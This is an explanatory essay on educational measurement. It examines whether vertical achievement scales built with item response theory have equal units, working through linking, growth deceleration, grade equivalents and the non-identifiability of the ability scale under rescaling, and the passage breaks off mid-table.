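# Do Vertical Achievement Scales Have Equal Units?

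## What is a vertical scale, and what would equal units mean?

A vertical scale puts scores from tests of different difficulty, usually tests for successive school grades, on a single range of numbers. Schools use it to track a child's growth from year to year. If a girl scores 400 in third grade and 420 in fourth, she has grown 20 points, even though she took two different tests. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025), a chapter of the handbook *Educational Measurement*, traces the idea to the early years of mental testing. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published an intelligence test in 1905 as a series of tasks of increasing difficulty, and their 1908 revision grouped the tasks by age, from 3 to 13. In 1925 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone found a way to place the tasks for all ages on one continuous scale. Programs such as the Iowa Test of Basic Skills and MAP Growth, an American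 test for kindergarten to grade 12, have reported scores on vertical scales. Comparing one child's 20-point growth with another's makes sense only if a point is the same size everywhere on the scale, and specialists have disagreed for at least forty years about whether it is.

### Linking tests through shared items

Raw scores cannot show growth across grades. Tong and Kolen (2010), in *Scaling*, a teaching module for test specialists, imagine a student who answers 20 of 30 questions correctly two years in a row. If the second test was harder, the student has learned something, but the raw score has not changed.

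The usual remedy is to put some of the same items (the field's word for questions) on both tests. Briggs, in *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*, gives an example with 1,000 simulated pupils in each of grades 3 to 6. Each grade takes a 20-item test that shares ten items with the test for each neighboring grade. Because the tests get harder as the pupils get better, the average number correct stays nearly the same across grades (10.2, 10.5, 10.3 and 9.7). Briggs then analyzes each grade separately, placing the difficulties of that grade's items on a scale where zero is the average pupil in that grade.

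The ten items common to grades 3 and 4 come out 0.817 units harder in the third-grade analysis than in the fourth-grade analysis. If the difficulty of the items has not changed, the difference must come from the pupils, so the average fourth grader is 0.817 units above the average third grader. The same comparison gives 0.567 units between grades 4 and 5 and 0.401 between grades 5 and 6. Adding these differences together, which is called chain linking, puts the four grade averages at 0, 0.817, 1.384 and 1.785 on the third-grade scale. Briggs had simulated the pupils with averages of 0, 0.8, 1.4 and 1.8, so the method recovered them well. The conditions were favorable, because simulated pupils answer exactly as the model assumes.

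This kind of linking assumes that a shared item is equally hard for pupils of the same ability in both grades. Moses counts this among the method's strong and possibly unrealistic assumptions. It can fail because of what pupils have recently been taught. For example, a class that has just spent a term on division will find division items easier than its general level in mathematics would suggest.

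Test developers also collect the data in different ways. For the Iowa tests, pupils in all grades take one special test that spans the whole range of content, and the developers link the grade tests through it. Tong and Kolen expect this design to give different results from linking through items shared by neighboring grades, especially in subjects that follow the curriculum closely. Shared items measure growth on the content those two grades have in common, whereas the special test measures growth over the whole subject.

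The order of scores is enough for a teacher to see that a pupil has moved up, but not to compare differences from different parts of the scale. Such comparisons are needed to judge whether Paula gained more than John if she started far below him, whether children learn more between third and fourth grade than between seventh and eighth, or whether a reading program helped weak readers as much as strong ones.

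### Four kinds of scale

The vocabulary for this problem comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. A British committee of 19 members had spent most of the 1930s considering whether human sensation can be measured, and ended as divided as it began. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed calling any assignment of numerals by a consistent rule "measurement" and then asking what kind of measurement it is. The answer depends on the scale's admissible transformations, which are the changes to its numbers that leave it serving every purpose it served before.

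| Scale | What its user can establish | Admissible transformations | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | same or different | any one-to-one swap of labels | numbers on football players |
| Ordinal | greater or less | any increasing function, x′ = g(x) | hardness of minerals |
| Interval | equality of differences | x′ = ax + b, with a positive | Celsius and Fahrenheit, calendar dates |
| Ratio | equality of ratios | x′ = ax, with a positive | length, weight |

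For example, temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit. The steps between them are equal on both scales, at 10 degrees Celsius or 18 degrees Fahrenheit. The ratios differ, because 20 is twice 10 but 68 is not twice 50, so it is wrong to call 20 degrees Celsius "twice as hot" as 10. Squaring the Celsius numbers gives 100, 400 and 900, which keeps their order but makes the steps unequal, at 300 and 500. Squaring is inadmissible for temperature because something besides the order of the readings fixes the spacing. Stevens points to equal volumes of expansion, which in a mercury thermometer means equal lengths of the column.

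The interval claim for a vertical scale is that a rise from 400 to 420 is the same amount of growth in achievement as a rise from 600 to 620, and that the same holds for any two equal differences on the scale. If the claim is true, a publisher may change the scores only by a straight-line formula. If the scale is only ordinal, the publisher could equally well square every score and divide by 1,000. A pupil who rose from 400 to 420 would then go from 160 to 176.4, and a pupil who rose from 600 to 620 would go from 360 to 384.4, so the second would appear to have grown about 1.5 times as much as the first. Taking square roots instead would make the first pupil appear to have grown more.

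If a vertical scale has equal units, 20 points represent the same amount of achievement anywhere on it, but they may differ in value and in how hard they are to gain. The Center for Assessment's *Student Growth Measures for Accountability* gives an example from running. Taking two minutes off a mile time is the same improvement in time for a ten-minute miler and a six-minute miler, though only the six-minute miler would then be among the fastest people alive. Similarly, a scale can have equal units even if 20 points take longer to gain at the top than at the bottom.

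### The models behind the scores

Most vertical scales now come from item response theory (IRT), a family of models that give the probability of a correct answer from a person's ability and the properties of the item. "Ability" here means whatever the person can currently do in the subject, whether by talent or by teaching. The simplest version is the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960:

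P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

P is the probability of a correct answer, θ (theta) is the pupil's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale. A pupil whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 0.50 probability of answering correctly. The probability is 0.73 if the pupil's ability is one unit above the difficulty, and 0.88 if it is two units above.

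The unit of the Rasch scale is the logit. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and in the Rasch model the natural logarithm of the odds is θ − b. One more logit of ability therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.72, on every item and from any starting point. For example, odds of 1 to 1 become 2.72 to 1 after one logit and 7.39 to 1 after two. The difference of 0.817 between Briggs's third and fourth graders was in logits.

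Two further models relax the assumption that items differ only in difficulty. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

For a pupil one logit above the item's difficulty, P is 0.88 if a is 2 and only 0.62 if a is 0.5. The three-parameter model adds a floor, c, for lucky guesses:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

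On a multiple-choice item with four options, c might be 0.25. If a is 1, a pupil three logits below the item's difficulty then has a 0.29 probability of answering correctly, compared with 0.05 under the Rasch model.

The choice of model affects the case for equal intervals. In the Rasch model, item curves never cross, so the easier of two items is easier for every pupil. The two- and three-parameter models let items differ in discrimination, so one item can be easier than another for weak pupils but harder for strong ones. Moses reports that this makes equal intervals harder to defend for these models, but that they fit real answers more closely than the Rasch model does. A test maker may therefore have to choose between a closer fit and a stronger case for equal intervals.

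None of the models determines a zero point or the size of a unit. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) explain in *Item Response Theory* that, for a model of this family, an analyst can shift and stretch the ability variable, adjust the item parameters to match, and leave the predicted answers unchanged. Analysts usually set the average ability at 0 and the variance at 1. Publishers then convert the result into more convenient numbers. Suppose a publisher uses the Rasch model and reports scores as 500 + 50θ, where θ is ability. Scores of 400 and 420 correspond to abilities of −2 and −1.6, and scores of 600 and 620 to abilities of 2 and 2.4. Both 20-point rises equal 0.4 logits, and both multiply the odds of success on any given item by 1.49.

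In the Rasch model, then, the two rises are equal in the sense that both multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. Whether they also represent the same amount of learning depends partly on whether an ability scale with different spacing could describe the same answers.

### Why percent correct and percentile ranks fall short

Percent correct has equal units as a count of items but not as a measure of achievement, because which of two pupils gains more can depend on which items the test contains. Suppose Anna's ability rises from −1 to 0 in the Rasch model, and Ben's rises from 1 to 2. On an easy test, where every item has difficulty −1.5, Anna's expected score rises from 62 to 82 percent and Ben's from 92 to 97. On a hard test, where every item has difficulty 1.5, Anna's rises from 8 to 18 percent and Ben's from 38 to 62. Anna gains more on the easy test and Ben gains more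 on the hard one, even though their changes in ability are the same in both cases.

Percentile ranks have a different defect. A pupil's percentile rank is the percentage of a reference group who score at or below her level, so moving up one rank means overtaking a fixed share of that group. Each step would represent the same gain in achievement only if the group were spread evenly across the range of achievement. A small improvement moves a pupil past many others in the middle, where pupils cluster, but past few near the top.

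Percentile ranks and test scores put people in the same order but can give very different distances between them. In 1995, the makers of the SAT, a college admission test, reset its scale so that a reference group would have roughly normally distributed scores, with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 110. With that distribution, going from the 50th to the 60th percentile takes about 28 points, while going from the 89th to the 99th takes about 121. This doesn't make SAT points equal units, because the test's makers chose the normal shape.

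### What the profession says

Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, whose 1968 textbook laid the foundations of modern test theory, noted that the field most often specifies interval measurement. But they acknowledged, in a passage Moses reprints, that they would at times treat scores as interval even though the procedure and the theory behind it gave "only a nominal or, at best, an ordinal scale." They argued that such a scale should be judged by its usefulness. Stevens, too, had accepted the practice. He thought that most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal and that averages computed on them were wrong to the extent that the intervals were unequal, but he saw no good purpose in outlawing a practice that often led to fruitful results.

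In the current handbook, Moses defines scale scores as numbers or ordered indicators that reflect increasing levels of achievement. This definition requires only order. Moses describes vertical scaling as linking tests that measure similar things with similar reliability but differ in difficulty and in the pupils who take them. Its purpose is to produce a "developmental" scale on which schools can observe growth. The growth they observe depends on the method the developer chooses, and Moses repeats a colleague's description of the result as a "ruler that bends."

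Moses lists three starting points for getting equal intervals. The first is to treat the number of correct answers as an index of performance on that particular test. The second is to use Rasch abilities, if the data demonstrably meet the conditions for intervals. The third is to use abilities from the two- or three-parameter models and argue that those models allow only linear transformations of the scale. These approaches cannot all give equal intervals for the same test, because their scores are not linear functions of one another.

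Some test makers say that a rise of 20 points means the same amount of growth anywhere on their scale. NWEA's *MAP Growth Technical Report for 2024–2025* (2026) describes the MAP Growth scale, which runs from about 100 to 350, as a vertical scale with equal-interval units. The report bases this claim on the Rasch model and says that equal intervals are the reason subtracting one score from another measures learning. NWEA's *How the MAP Growth RIT scale offers valuable insights into student growth*, written for teachers, says that growth from 150 to 151 is the same amount of learning as growth from 250 to 251.

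The other answer is that a vertical scale puts scores in order, but its spacing depends on the model and method its makers chose. The Center for Assessment, which advises American states on testing, calls the matter "open to debate" and lists published critiques of the claim that the units are equal, starting in 1984, and rebuttals starting in 1985.

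## What do growth curves on vertical scales look like?

On most vertical scales built with IRT, the average child gains fewer points each year than the year before. Specialists call this deceleration. If every point represents the same amount of learning, children learn a great deal in the early grades and very little by the end of high school.

*Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* (Ballou, 2009) gives figures for two American testing programs, the Comprehensive Test of Basic Skills (CTBS) and NWEA's reading and math tests. The CTBS figures come from the sample of pupils whose scores set the norms in 1981, the year the publisher first used IRT to scale the test. The NWEA figures cover everyone who took its tests in the fall of 2005. The table gives the difference between the average scores of neighboring grades.

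| Grades | CTBS reading | CTBS math computation | NWEA reading | NWEA math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 91 | 186 | – | – |
| 2 to 3 | 43 | 67 | 14.7 | 14.0 |
| 3 to 4 | 30 | 33 | 9.5 | 10.9 |
| 4 to 5 | 26 | 23 | 6.9 | 8.5 |
| 5 to 6 | 19 | 14 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| 8 to 9 | 17 | 8 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 11 to 12 | 5 | 0 | – | – |

CTBS and NWEA points are different units, so only the trend within each column is informative. The last CTBS reading gain is about one-eighteenth of the first. Gains declined less sharply on Terra Nova, the publisher's next series. In Mississippi in 2001, Terra Nova reading gains fell from 23.8 points between grades 2 and 3 to 9.2 between grades 6 and 7, then rose to 12.4.

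Gains shrank in all four of the cases below, but the spread of scores within a grade changed less consistently. In CTBS reading the standard deviation fell from 85 points in grade 1 to 55 in grade 12, and in computation it fell from 158 to 20. In NWEA reading it hardly changed (16.2 in grade 2, 15.3 in grade 9), and in NWEA math it grew from 11.8 to 17.4.

The NWEA figures rule out one possible artifact, which is error in linking separate grade tests. When a publisher links such tests, an error in one link shifts every grade above it. NWEA has no grade-level tests to link, because its computer draws each pupil's items from one large bank that serves all grades, and the gains still shrink. NWEA's *MAP Growth Item Calibration Investigation with Focused Samples* (2021) reports that the samples used to set an item's difficulty typically mix pupils from several grades. Each item then gets one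 difficulty, which is assumed to hold for everybody, so differences in recent teaching can still distort the comparison between grades.

Both sets of figures also compare third graders with different children who were in second grade the same year. Briggs and Weeks (2009), in *The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations*, followed the same children over time. They built eight vertical scales from the reading answers of two statewide Colorado cohorts, one followed from grade 3 to 6 and the other from grade 4 to 7, by varying the IRT model, the linking method and the ability estimation method. Growth slowed on all eight scales, but the amount varied because these choices stretched or compressed the scale.

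### Sixteen states compared

*A Meta-Analysis of Growth Trends from Vertically Scaled Assessments* (Dadey and Briggs, 2012) is the widest comparison of state tests. It covers grades 3 to 8 in 16 states in 2007–08, using the average and standard deviation of scores in each grade. To make the states comparable, Dadey and Briggs divided each gain between grades by the typical standard deviation of the two grades. A result of 0.50 means that the average score in the higher grade was half a standard deviation above the average in the lower grade.

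| Grades | Reading, mean of 16 states | Math, mean of 16 states |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| 5 to 6 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

When Dadey and Briggs fitted a straight line to each state's gains, the line sloped downward in 15 of the 16 states in reading and in 14 in math. The slopes were modest, and part of the early drop in reading gains comes from Wyoming, where the average score rose by 1.29 standard deviations between grades 3 and 4 and then fell by 0.20. Without Wyoming, the first two reading gains are 0.50 and 0.38.

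Three of the states tested in the fall, when the difference between third and fourth graders mostly reflects what children learn during third grade. In math, those states started with larger gains (0.74, against 0.47 in the states that tested in spring), and their gains then fell about two and a half times as fast. This is consistent with growth slowing most sharply in the earliest grades. *Performance Trajectories and Performance Gaps as Achievement Effect-Size Benchmarks for Educational Interventions* (Bloom, Hill and colleagues, 2008) reports a similar pattern in seven nationally normed tests, with large gains in early elementary school and gradually smaller ones later. More recently, Briggs gave his simulated pupils shrinking gains because he regards that as the usual pattern in real data.

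The gains behind these averages differ widely between states. From grade 7 to 8, the reading gain was 0.13 standard deviations in Arizona and 0.59 in New Mexico. It is hard to believe that eighth graders in New Mexico learned four and a half times as much. The documented features of the scales, such as the IRT model, accounted for little of this variation. Dadey and Briggs note that the states published few details about how they chose their linking items.

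In two of the states, the initial linking showed average scores falling from one grade to the next. The states and their contractors adjusted the upper-grade scores until the averages followed a smooth curve, instead of reporting the drop. Dadey and Briggs point out that such adjustments could produce any growth pattern someone wanted. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't undo the adjustments, because it removes differences in unit size between scales but not uneven spacing within a scale.

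### Other scales give other shapes

Before 1981 the CTBS used Thurstone's method, which sets the scale's spacing by assuming that ability in each grade follows a normal curve. Suppose 50 percent of third graders and 69 percent of fourth graders answer an item correctly. The item must lie at the third-grade average and half a standard deviation below the fourth-grade average. With several shared items, the analyst can work out the distance between the two averages and the ratio of the spreads. Ballou calls the normality assumption ad hoc.

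A pupil has a grade equivalent of 5 if she performs as well as the median fifth grader. The median pupil in the norm group therefore gains exactly one unit a year by definition, even if children learn less in later grades.

*Grade Equivalent and IRT Representations of Growth* (Schulz and Nicewander, 1997) compares growth on Thurstone, IRT and grade-equivalent scales. Average growth slows with age on both Thurstone and IRT scales. The spread of scores within a grade has traditionally increased with age on Thurstone and grade-equivalent scales, but stayed the same or shrunk on IRT scales made from the same or similar data. There are exceptions, such as a high school vocabulary test on which the spread grew under both IRT and Thurstone scaling.

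Briggs's simulated pupils, who average 0, 0.8, 1.4 and 1.8 logits in grades 3 to 6, illustrate how grade equivalents produce a widening spread. A third grader 0.4 logits above average is halfway to the fourth-grade average, so her grade equivalent is 3.5. A fifth grader 0.4 logits above average matches the sixth-grade average, so his is 6.0. The same lead in logits equals half a year in third grade and a full year in fifth.

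Schulz and Nicewander assumed that average ability rises by less each year from grade 1 to grade 12, and that its standard deviation is the same in every grade. They then converted the same abilities to grade equivalents. On that scale, average growth was steady and the standard deviation roughly tripled, from 0.68 in grade 1 to 2.0 in grade 12.

### Hoover, Yen and the missing gap

This difference started a long argument among test specialists. In 1984 H. D. Hoover, who helped write the Iowa tests, attacked the IRT results as implausible and recommended grade equivalents for following children through elementary school. He argued that parents and teachers understood grade equivalents better than other scores.

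Growth on IRT scales could look odd, as the CTBS norms show. A second grader one standard deviation below the reading average scored 501, and a third grader in the same position scored 557, a difference of 56 points. One standard deviation above the average, the scores were 657 and 687, a difference of 30. Weak readers therefore had to gain nearly twice as many points as strong readers to keep the same position relative to their grade. Many teachers would expect the reverse, with able children pulling further ahead, and that is what happens in grade equivalents.

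George Burket replied to Hoover the same year. In 1988, Hoover, S. E. Phillips and H. F. Clarizio debated Wendy Yen, whose 1986 paper is the source of the CTBS figures, over how much growth to expect from low achievers. "Conflicting growth expectations cannot both be real" was one of Phillips and Clarizio's replies.

Yen had already questioned in 1986 whether a correct scale exists. A child learns the names of letters, later their sounds, and later still the meaning of groups of letters, and Yen asked how such different accomplishments could lie a definite number of units apart on one trait. Without an answer, no scale is the right one, and a scale's failure to match common sense doesn't show that another scale is more accurate. This argument removes Hoover's reason for rejecting the IRT curve, but also any reason to read that curve as the true course of learning.

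The shrinking spread has mostly disappeared from later data. In *Vertical Scaling and No Child Left Behind*, Yen later recalled it as a "brouhaha" that few test users noticed, since most compared pupils only within a grade. Yen credits better test design and better estimation software with making it disappear. Briggs and Weeks saw little sign of it on their eight scales, and Dadey and Briggs found limited evidence of it in reading and almost none in math. The slowdown in average growth has persisted, and so has the conflict with grade equivalents. Schulz and Nicewander's calculation shows that this conflict arises even when the spread on the IRT scale is constant.

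### Three explanations of the slowdown

Children may really learn less each year than the year before. The tests, or the links between them, may distort growth. Or a point may represent more achievement at the top of the scale than at the bottom. Each of these explanations could account for part of the curve.

For some skills, learning plausibly does slow down. Yen reports that on tests for children who are learning English, listening and speaking scores rise quickly in the early grades and then level off, while reading and writing scores keep rising. Scores that stop rising are stronger evidence of slower learning than scores that rise more slowly, because a pupil whose score stays the same on one scale also stays the same on any other scale that keeps scores in the same order.

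The test itself can distort a growth curve. Nationally normed tests typically show very little growth in the last two or three years of high school. Yen suggests that these tests match the high school curriculum less closely than the elementary one, and that older students may not try as hard. Either would make scores level off even if students were still learning.

The choice of items used to link grades can also affect the size of the differences between them. Student, Briggs and Davis (2025), in *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling*, studied i-Ready, a commercial math test, in grades 3 to 7. They linked each pair of grades with the Rasch model in several ways. The differences between grades were much larger when the shared items came from the upper grade's content than when they came from the lower grade's. A mixture of items gave results in between.

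Recent teaching is a likely reason. Suppose fourth graders are truly 0.8 logits ahead of third graders, and the shared items are about fractions, which only the fourth graders have studied. If those items are half a logit harder for a third grader than for a fourth grader of the same general ability, the link will put the grades 1.3 logits apart. Items on third-grade content could make the gap look too small, if fourth graders have forgotten some of that content. According to *Vertical Scaling with Moderated Nonlinear Factor Analysis*, a preprint by Sanford Student, such differences don't bias the link if they are symmetric, because they cancel out. In the i-Ready data, the upper-grade items implied the most growth, but they also raised more doubts about whether scores in the two grades were comparable.

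A bias of this kind changes the size of every gain. It would create a false slowdown only if it changed steadily from grade to grade, adding more to the early gains than to the later ones. Analysts can partly test for such distortion with ordinary test data, either by comparing how the same items function in different grades or by linking the grades with different sets of items and seeing whether the slowdown persists.

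The third explanation, unequal units, is harder to test. Ballou introduces it with two sets of seven math items from NWEA's bank. The easy set requires addition, subtraction and simple charts. The hard set includes decimals, polynomials, solid geometry and percentages. Student A can answer two of the easy items, and student B can answer two of the hard ones. Which of them must learn more mathematics to answer all seven?

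Under the Rasch model, the amounts are the same. Raising the chance of success from 10 to 90 percent takes 4.39 logits on any item, easy or hard. Ballou put the question to faculty and graduate students in a department of Vanderbilt University's school of education, and only 15 of the 108 who responded said the amounts were equal. Of the rest, 47 chose student B, 13 chose student A, and 33 thought the question had no determinate answer. Ballou did not present this as a scientific survey, and some respondents took "more mathematics" to mean more study time, which is a different quantity. Still, if the people who chose B are right about what achievement means, a logit represents more achievement at the top of the scale, and later gains look smaller than they are.

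### Why scores cannot decide between slower learning and unequal units

The difficulty comes down to one relation:

points gained = achievement gained ÷ achievement per point

NWEA's reading gain is 14.74 points between grades 2 and 3 and 1.92 points between grades 8 and 9. If a point represents the same amount of achievement in both places, the older pupils learned about 13 percent as much in a year as the younger ones. But the two groups learned the same amount if a point represents 7.7 times as much achievement higher on the scale. Testing more children, writing more items or following pupils for longer would measure the gains in points more precisely, but would not show how much achievement a point represents. A gently curved rescaling can be enough to make the yearly gains nearly equal, as Ballou found in data from one southern state.

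Comparing each gain with the spread of scores within a grade does not settle whether growth slows with age. If NWEA's reading scores follow a normal curve in each grade, about 18 percent of second graders score above the average third grader, while about 45 percent of eighth graders score above the average ninth grader. This overlap depends only on the order of pupils, so changing the spacing of the scale cannot remove it. But the overlap could be larger in later grades either because older pupils progress more slowly or because they progress at the same pace while the pupils within each grade move further apart. The IRT curve for reading corresponds to the first explanation, and grade equivalents correspond to the second. The same ambiguity affects the gains that Dadey and Briggs expressed in standard deviations.

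The question does have an answer for height. Schulz and Nicewander used height measurements of 160 boys between the ages of 3 and 18. The average boy grew 7.3 centimeters between his third and fourth birthdays and 1.0 centimeter between his seventeenth and eighteenth. When they converted each height to the age at which it was typical, which is the equivalent of a grade score, both gains became one year. Between the ages of 14 and 18, the standard deviation of height fell from 7.9 to 6.5 centimeters, but in age equivalents it rose from 1.8 to 3.9 years.

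Both scales put the boys in the same order at every age, but that order is all they have in common. We couldn't tell from the order alone whether growth slows down. We know that growth in height does because we can check with a ruler that the centimeter above 95 is as long as the centimeter above 177.

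## Could a rescaled ability variable fit the data equally well?

Test makers can't measure a child's knowledge of mathematics directly. They have only a table of right and wrong answers and a model that predicts them. An analyst can stretch or squeeze the ability scale in any way that preserves order, change the item curves to match, and get exactly the same predictions, so test makers can't tell from the answers which spacing of the scale is right.

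### Why the predictions stay the same

Let the probability that a pupil answers item i correctly be

Pᵢ = Fᵢ(θ)

where θ is the pupil's ability and Fᵢ is the item's curve. Choose any function g that always increases, and give each pupil the new score λ = g(θ). Since g never gives two different abilities the same score, it has an inverse, g⁻¹, which turns the new score back into the old ability. The same probability is therefore

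Pᵢ = Fᵢ(g⁻¹(λ))

The rescaled model has a new ability variable, λ, and a new curve for each item. Each new curve converts λ back to θ and then applies the item's old curve, so every pupil has the same chance of success on every item as before.

IRT models usually also assume that, for a pupil of given ability, success on one item does not change the chance of success on another. The probability of a set of answers is then the product of the probabilities of the individual answers. Rescaling leaves those probabilities unchanged, so the old and new models assign the same probability to any given set of answers. Van der Linden and Barrett (2015), in *Linking Item Response Model Parameters*, call two sets of parameter values "observationally equivalent" when they imply the same distribution of data. An analyst cannot then determine which set is true, however much data there is.

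### Steady growth can speed up or slow down

Suppose a girl's ability is 0 logits at the start, 1 logit after one year and 2 logits after two. Her growth is steady in logits. The Rasch model can also use her odds of success on an item of difficulty 0, ξ = exp(θ), as the ability variable. If β = exp(b) is the item's difficulty on the same scale, the model becomes

P = ξ / (ξ + β)

Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, a chapter of Lord and Novick's textbook, gives the Rasch model in this form as well as the logistic one. A third possibility is η = −exp(−θ), which is minus the girl's odds of failing an item of difficulty 0. It rises toward zero as she improves, and the model becomes

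P = 1 / (1 − ηβ)

| Ability scale | Start | After one year | After two years | First gain | Second gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits, θ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Odds of success, exp(θ) | 1 | 2.72 | 7.39 | 1.72 | 4.67 |
| Minus odds of failure, −exp(−θ) | −1 | −0.37 | −0.14 | 0.63 | 0.23 |

The girl's growth is steady on the first scale, speeds up on the second and slows down on the third, but all three give the same predictions. After one year, her chance of answering an item of difficulty 0 correctly is 2.72 / (2.72 + 1) on the odds scale and 1 / (1 + 0.37) on the third scale. Both equal 0.73, as in the logistic formula. On an item of difficulty 1, for which β is 2.72, her chances at the three times are 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73 on all three scales.

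The same change reverses the slowdown typical of vertical scales. A pupil who stays at the average in Briggs's simulation starts at 0 logits and gains 0.8, then 0.6, then 0.4. In odds, that pupil goes from 1 to 2.23, then 4.06, then 6.05, so the gains grow from 1.23 to 1.83 to 1.99.

Agreeing on a zero and a unit does not remove the problem, because it fixes only two points on the scale and not the spacing between them. Choi (2026), in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*, accepts that the data cannot distinguish one increasing rescaling from another, and concludes that something outside the data must fix an origin and a unit. Even with both fixed, the scales still disagree. If everyone agrees to call the girl's starting point 0 and her final point 2, then after one year she is at 1 on the logit scale, 0.54 on the odds scale and 1.46 on the third.

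### Lord's rescaling

Frederic Lord, the textbook's co-author, had a practical reason for rescaling ability, though the odds example may look contrived because schools do not report ability in odds. In *The 'ability' scale in item characteristic curve theory*, Lord (1975) examined six sets of test data and found that harder items tended to have higher discriminations. He called this an "unpleasant situation" and removed it by changing the ability scale.

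The remedy works because discrimination is a rise per unit of ability. If an analyst stretches the part of the scale where the hard items lie, the same rise in the chance of success takes more units, and the curves of those items become flatter. Ballou gives Lord's new scale, ω, as proportional to

−0.27 + 1.1694θ + 0.2252θ² + 0.0286θ³

This cubic always increases, so it keeps pupils in the same order. The step from −2 to −1 on the old scale becomes 0.69 on the new one, and the next three steps become 0.97, 1.42 and 2.05. The step from 1 to 2 is almost three times as large on the new scale as the step from −2 to −1. A pupil who gained one unit every year on the old scale would show accelerating growth on the new one.

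Lord found "no firm basis for preferring" the old scale as a measure of ability. The new scale has no better claim to equal units, since a lack of correlation between difficulty and discrimination only makes it tidier. Lord's result also makes it hard to say that difficult items discriminate better, because comparing the steepness of an easy item with that of a hard one requires assuming that a unit of ability is the same size at both levels of ability.

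Rescaling ability can also change where a test appears most precise. In *The Bit Scale*, Wallmark and Wiberg (2025) used an S-shaped curve to compress the ability scale of a three-item test into the range from 0 to 1. Each test taker's chance of success on each item stayed the same, but the curves showing where on the scale the test measures most precisely changed greatly. They call the usual ability scale "fundamentally ordinal" and propose reporting scores in bits, a unit of information, instead.

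### Does a good fit support equal intervals?

Part of IRT's early appeal was that a single set of abilities can account for the same pupils' different percent-correct scores on easy and hard tests. This does not show that the abilities have real units, which the percentages lack.

Mislevy (1987), in *Recent Developments in Item Response Theory with Implications for Teacher Certification*, rejected this conclusion in a passage that Ballou reprints. Mislevy objected that the reasoning goes "from model to data", whereas a test maker has to go from data to model. If one set of abilities and curves accounts for the answers, any increasing function of those abilities also accounts for them, with the curves adjusted to match. The fit of an IRT model is therefore not enough to support any claim about abilities beyond their order.

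Zwick (1992) went further, arguing that when a characteristic cannot be directly observed, claims that its scale has equal intervals are "not testable and are therefore meaningless." The article, *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends*, concerns the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the American survey that tracks pupils' achievement over time, and lists the indeterminacy of scales among the problems of reporting trends.

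Zwick's claim is stronger than Mislevy's, and the rescaling argument does not support it. Mislevy's claim is about what a model's fit can show, while Zwick's would also rule out every other kind of evidence. Physicists cannot observe temperature directly either, but they have good grounds for spacing its scale as they do. Whether there are similar grounds for achievement is a separate question.

### The reply that only linear changes are allowed

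Many psychometricians believe that ability can be rescaled only by changing its zero and its unit, because a logistic model leaves nothing else open. Ballou reports that they therefore conclude that ability has an interval scale.

The inference requires that no other changes be possible, and within the two-parameter model that is correct. Suppose two sets of numbers, one of them marked with asterisks, both satisfy the model and give the same probabilities. The exponents must then be equal:

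a*(θ* − b*) = a(θ − b)

Solving for the new ability gives

θ* = b* + (a/a*)(θ − b)

which is a straight line in θ. Van der Linden and Barrett prove the same result for the three-parameter model. They also prove a more general theorem, for models that require only that the probability change continuously and in one direction as each parameter changes. There the relation between the old and new abilities must preserve or reverse their order, but it need not be a straight line. The straight line appears only once both versions have to be logistic.

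The reply is therefore circular. A nonlinear rescaling of ability changes the shape of the curves, and according to the reply this is not allowed because the curves would no longer be logistic. But the logistic shape was itself a choice, which Birnbaum presents as a mathematically convenient substitute for the normal curve of earlier models. With a suitable choice of unit, the two curves never differ by as much as 0.01, so choosing between them hardly affects the spacing of the ability scale. Convenience is a sensible reason to choose a formula, but it isn't evidence that the units of ability are equal.

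The rule also gives conflicting answers for a single model. In the logistic form of the Rasch model, with the slope fixed at 1, the only change to ability that preserves the formula is adding a constant. In the odds form, P = ξ / (ξ + β), the only such change is multiplying by a positive constant. If preserving the formula were enough to establish equal units, both logits and odds would have them. They can't both have equal units, because the steps from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 logits are steps of 1.72 and 4.67 in odds.

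Supporters of the Rasch model have a better reason for its form. They require that a comparison between two people not depend on which items they took, a property they call specific objectivity. For example, *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), which describes how a test was developed, treats this as a requirement of measurement. If the answers do not fit the Rasch model, the developers are to revise the test and keep the model. If the answers fit well, the paper places people and items on an "interval scale."

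Specific objectivity does restrict the data, but the odds scale also satisfies it. Suppose Clara rises from 0 to 1 logit and David from 1 to 2. Each student's odds of success grow by a factor of 2.72 on every item, so their gains are equal when compared as ratios. If we instead compare the amounts added to the odds, Clara gains 1.72 and David 4.67 on an item of difficulty 0. On an item of difficulty 1, Clara gains 0.63 and David 1.72. These amounts depend on the item, but David's is 2.72 times Clara's on every item, so the conclusion that he gained more is also independent of the items.

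### Items with curves of their own

Evidence can still count against an IRT model. Birnbaum explains that an analyst may choose any increasing curve for a single item, since that choice merely defines the ability scale. If the curve is a straight line, for example, ability is the chance of success on that item. Once the analyst has chosen that curve, the curves of all the other items are matters of fact.

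This makes the logistic model testable. If the two-parameter model holds on some ability scale, the log odds of a correct answer to every item are a straight-line function of ability on that scale. As Choi points out, the log odds on any item must then be a straight-line function of the log odds on any other. Here is an invented example with three groups of pupils, in order of ability.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | First step in log odds | Second step in log odds |
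|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success on item A | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.69 | 0.54 |
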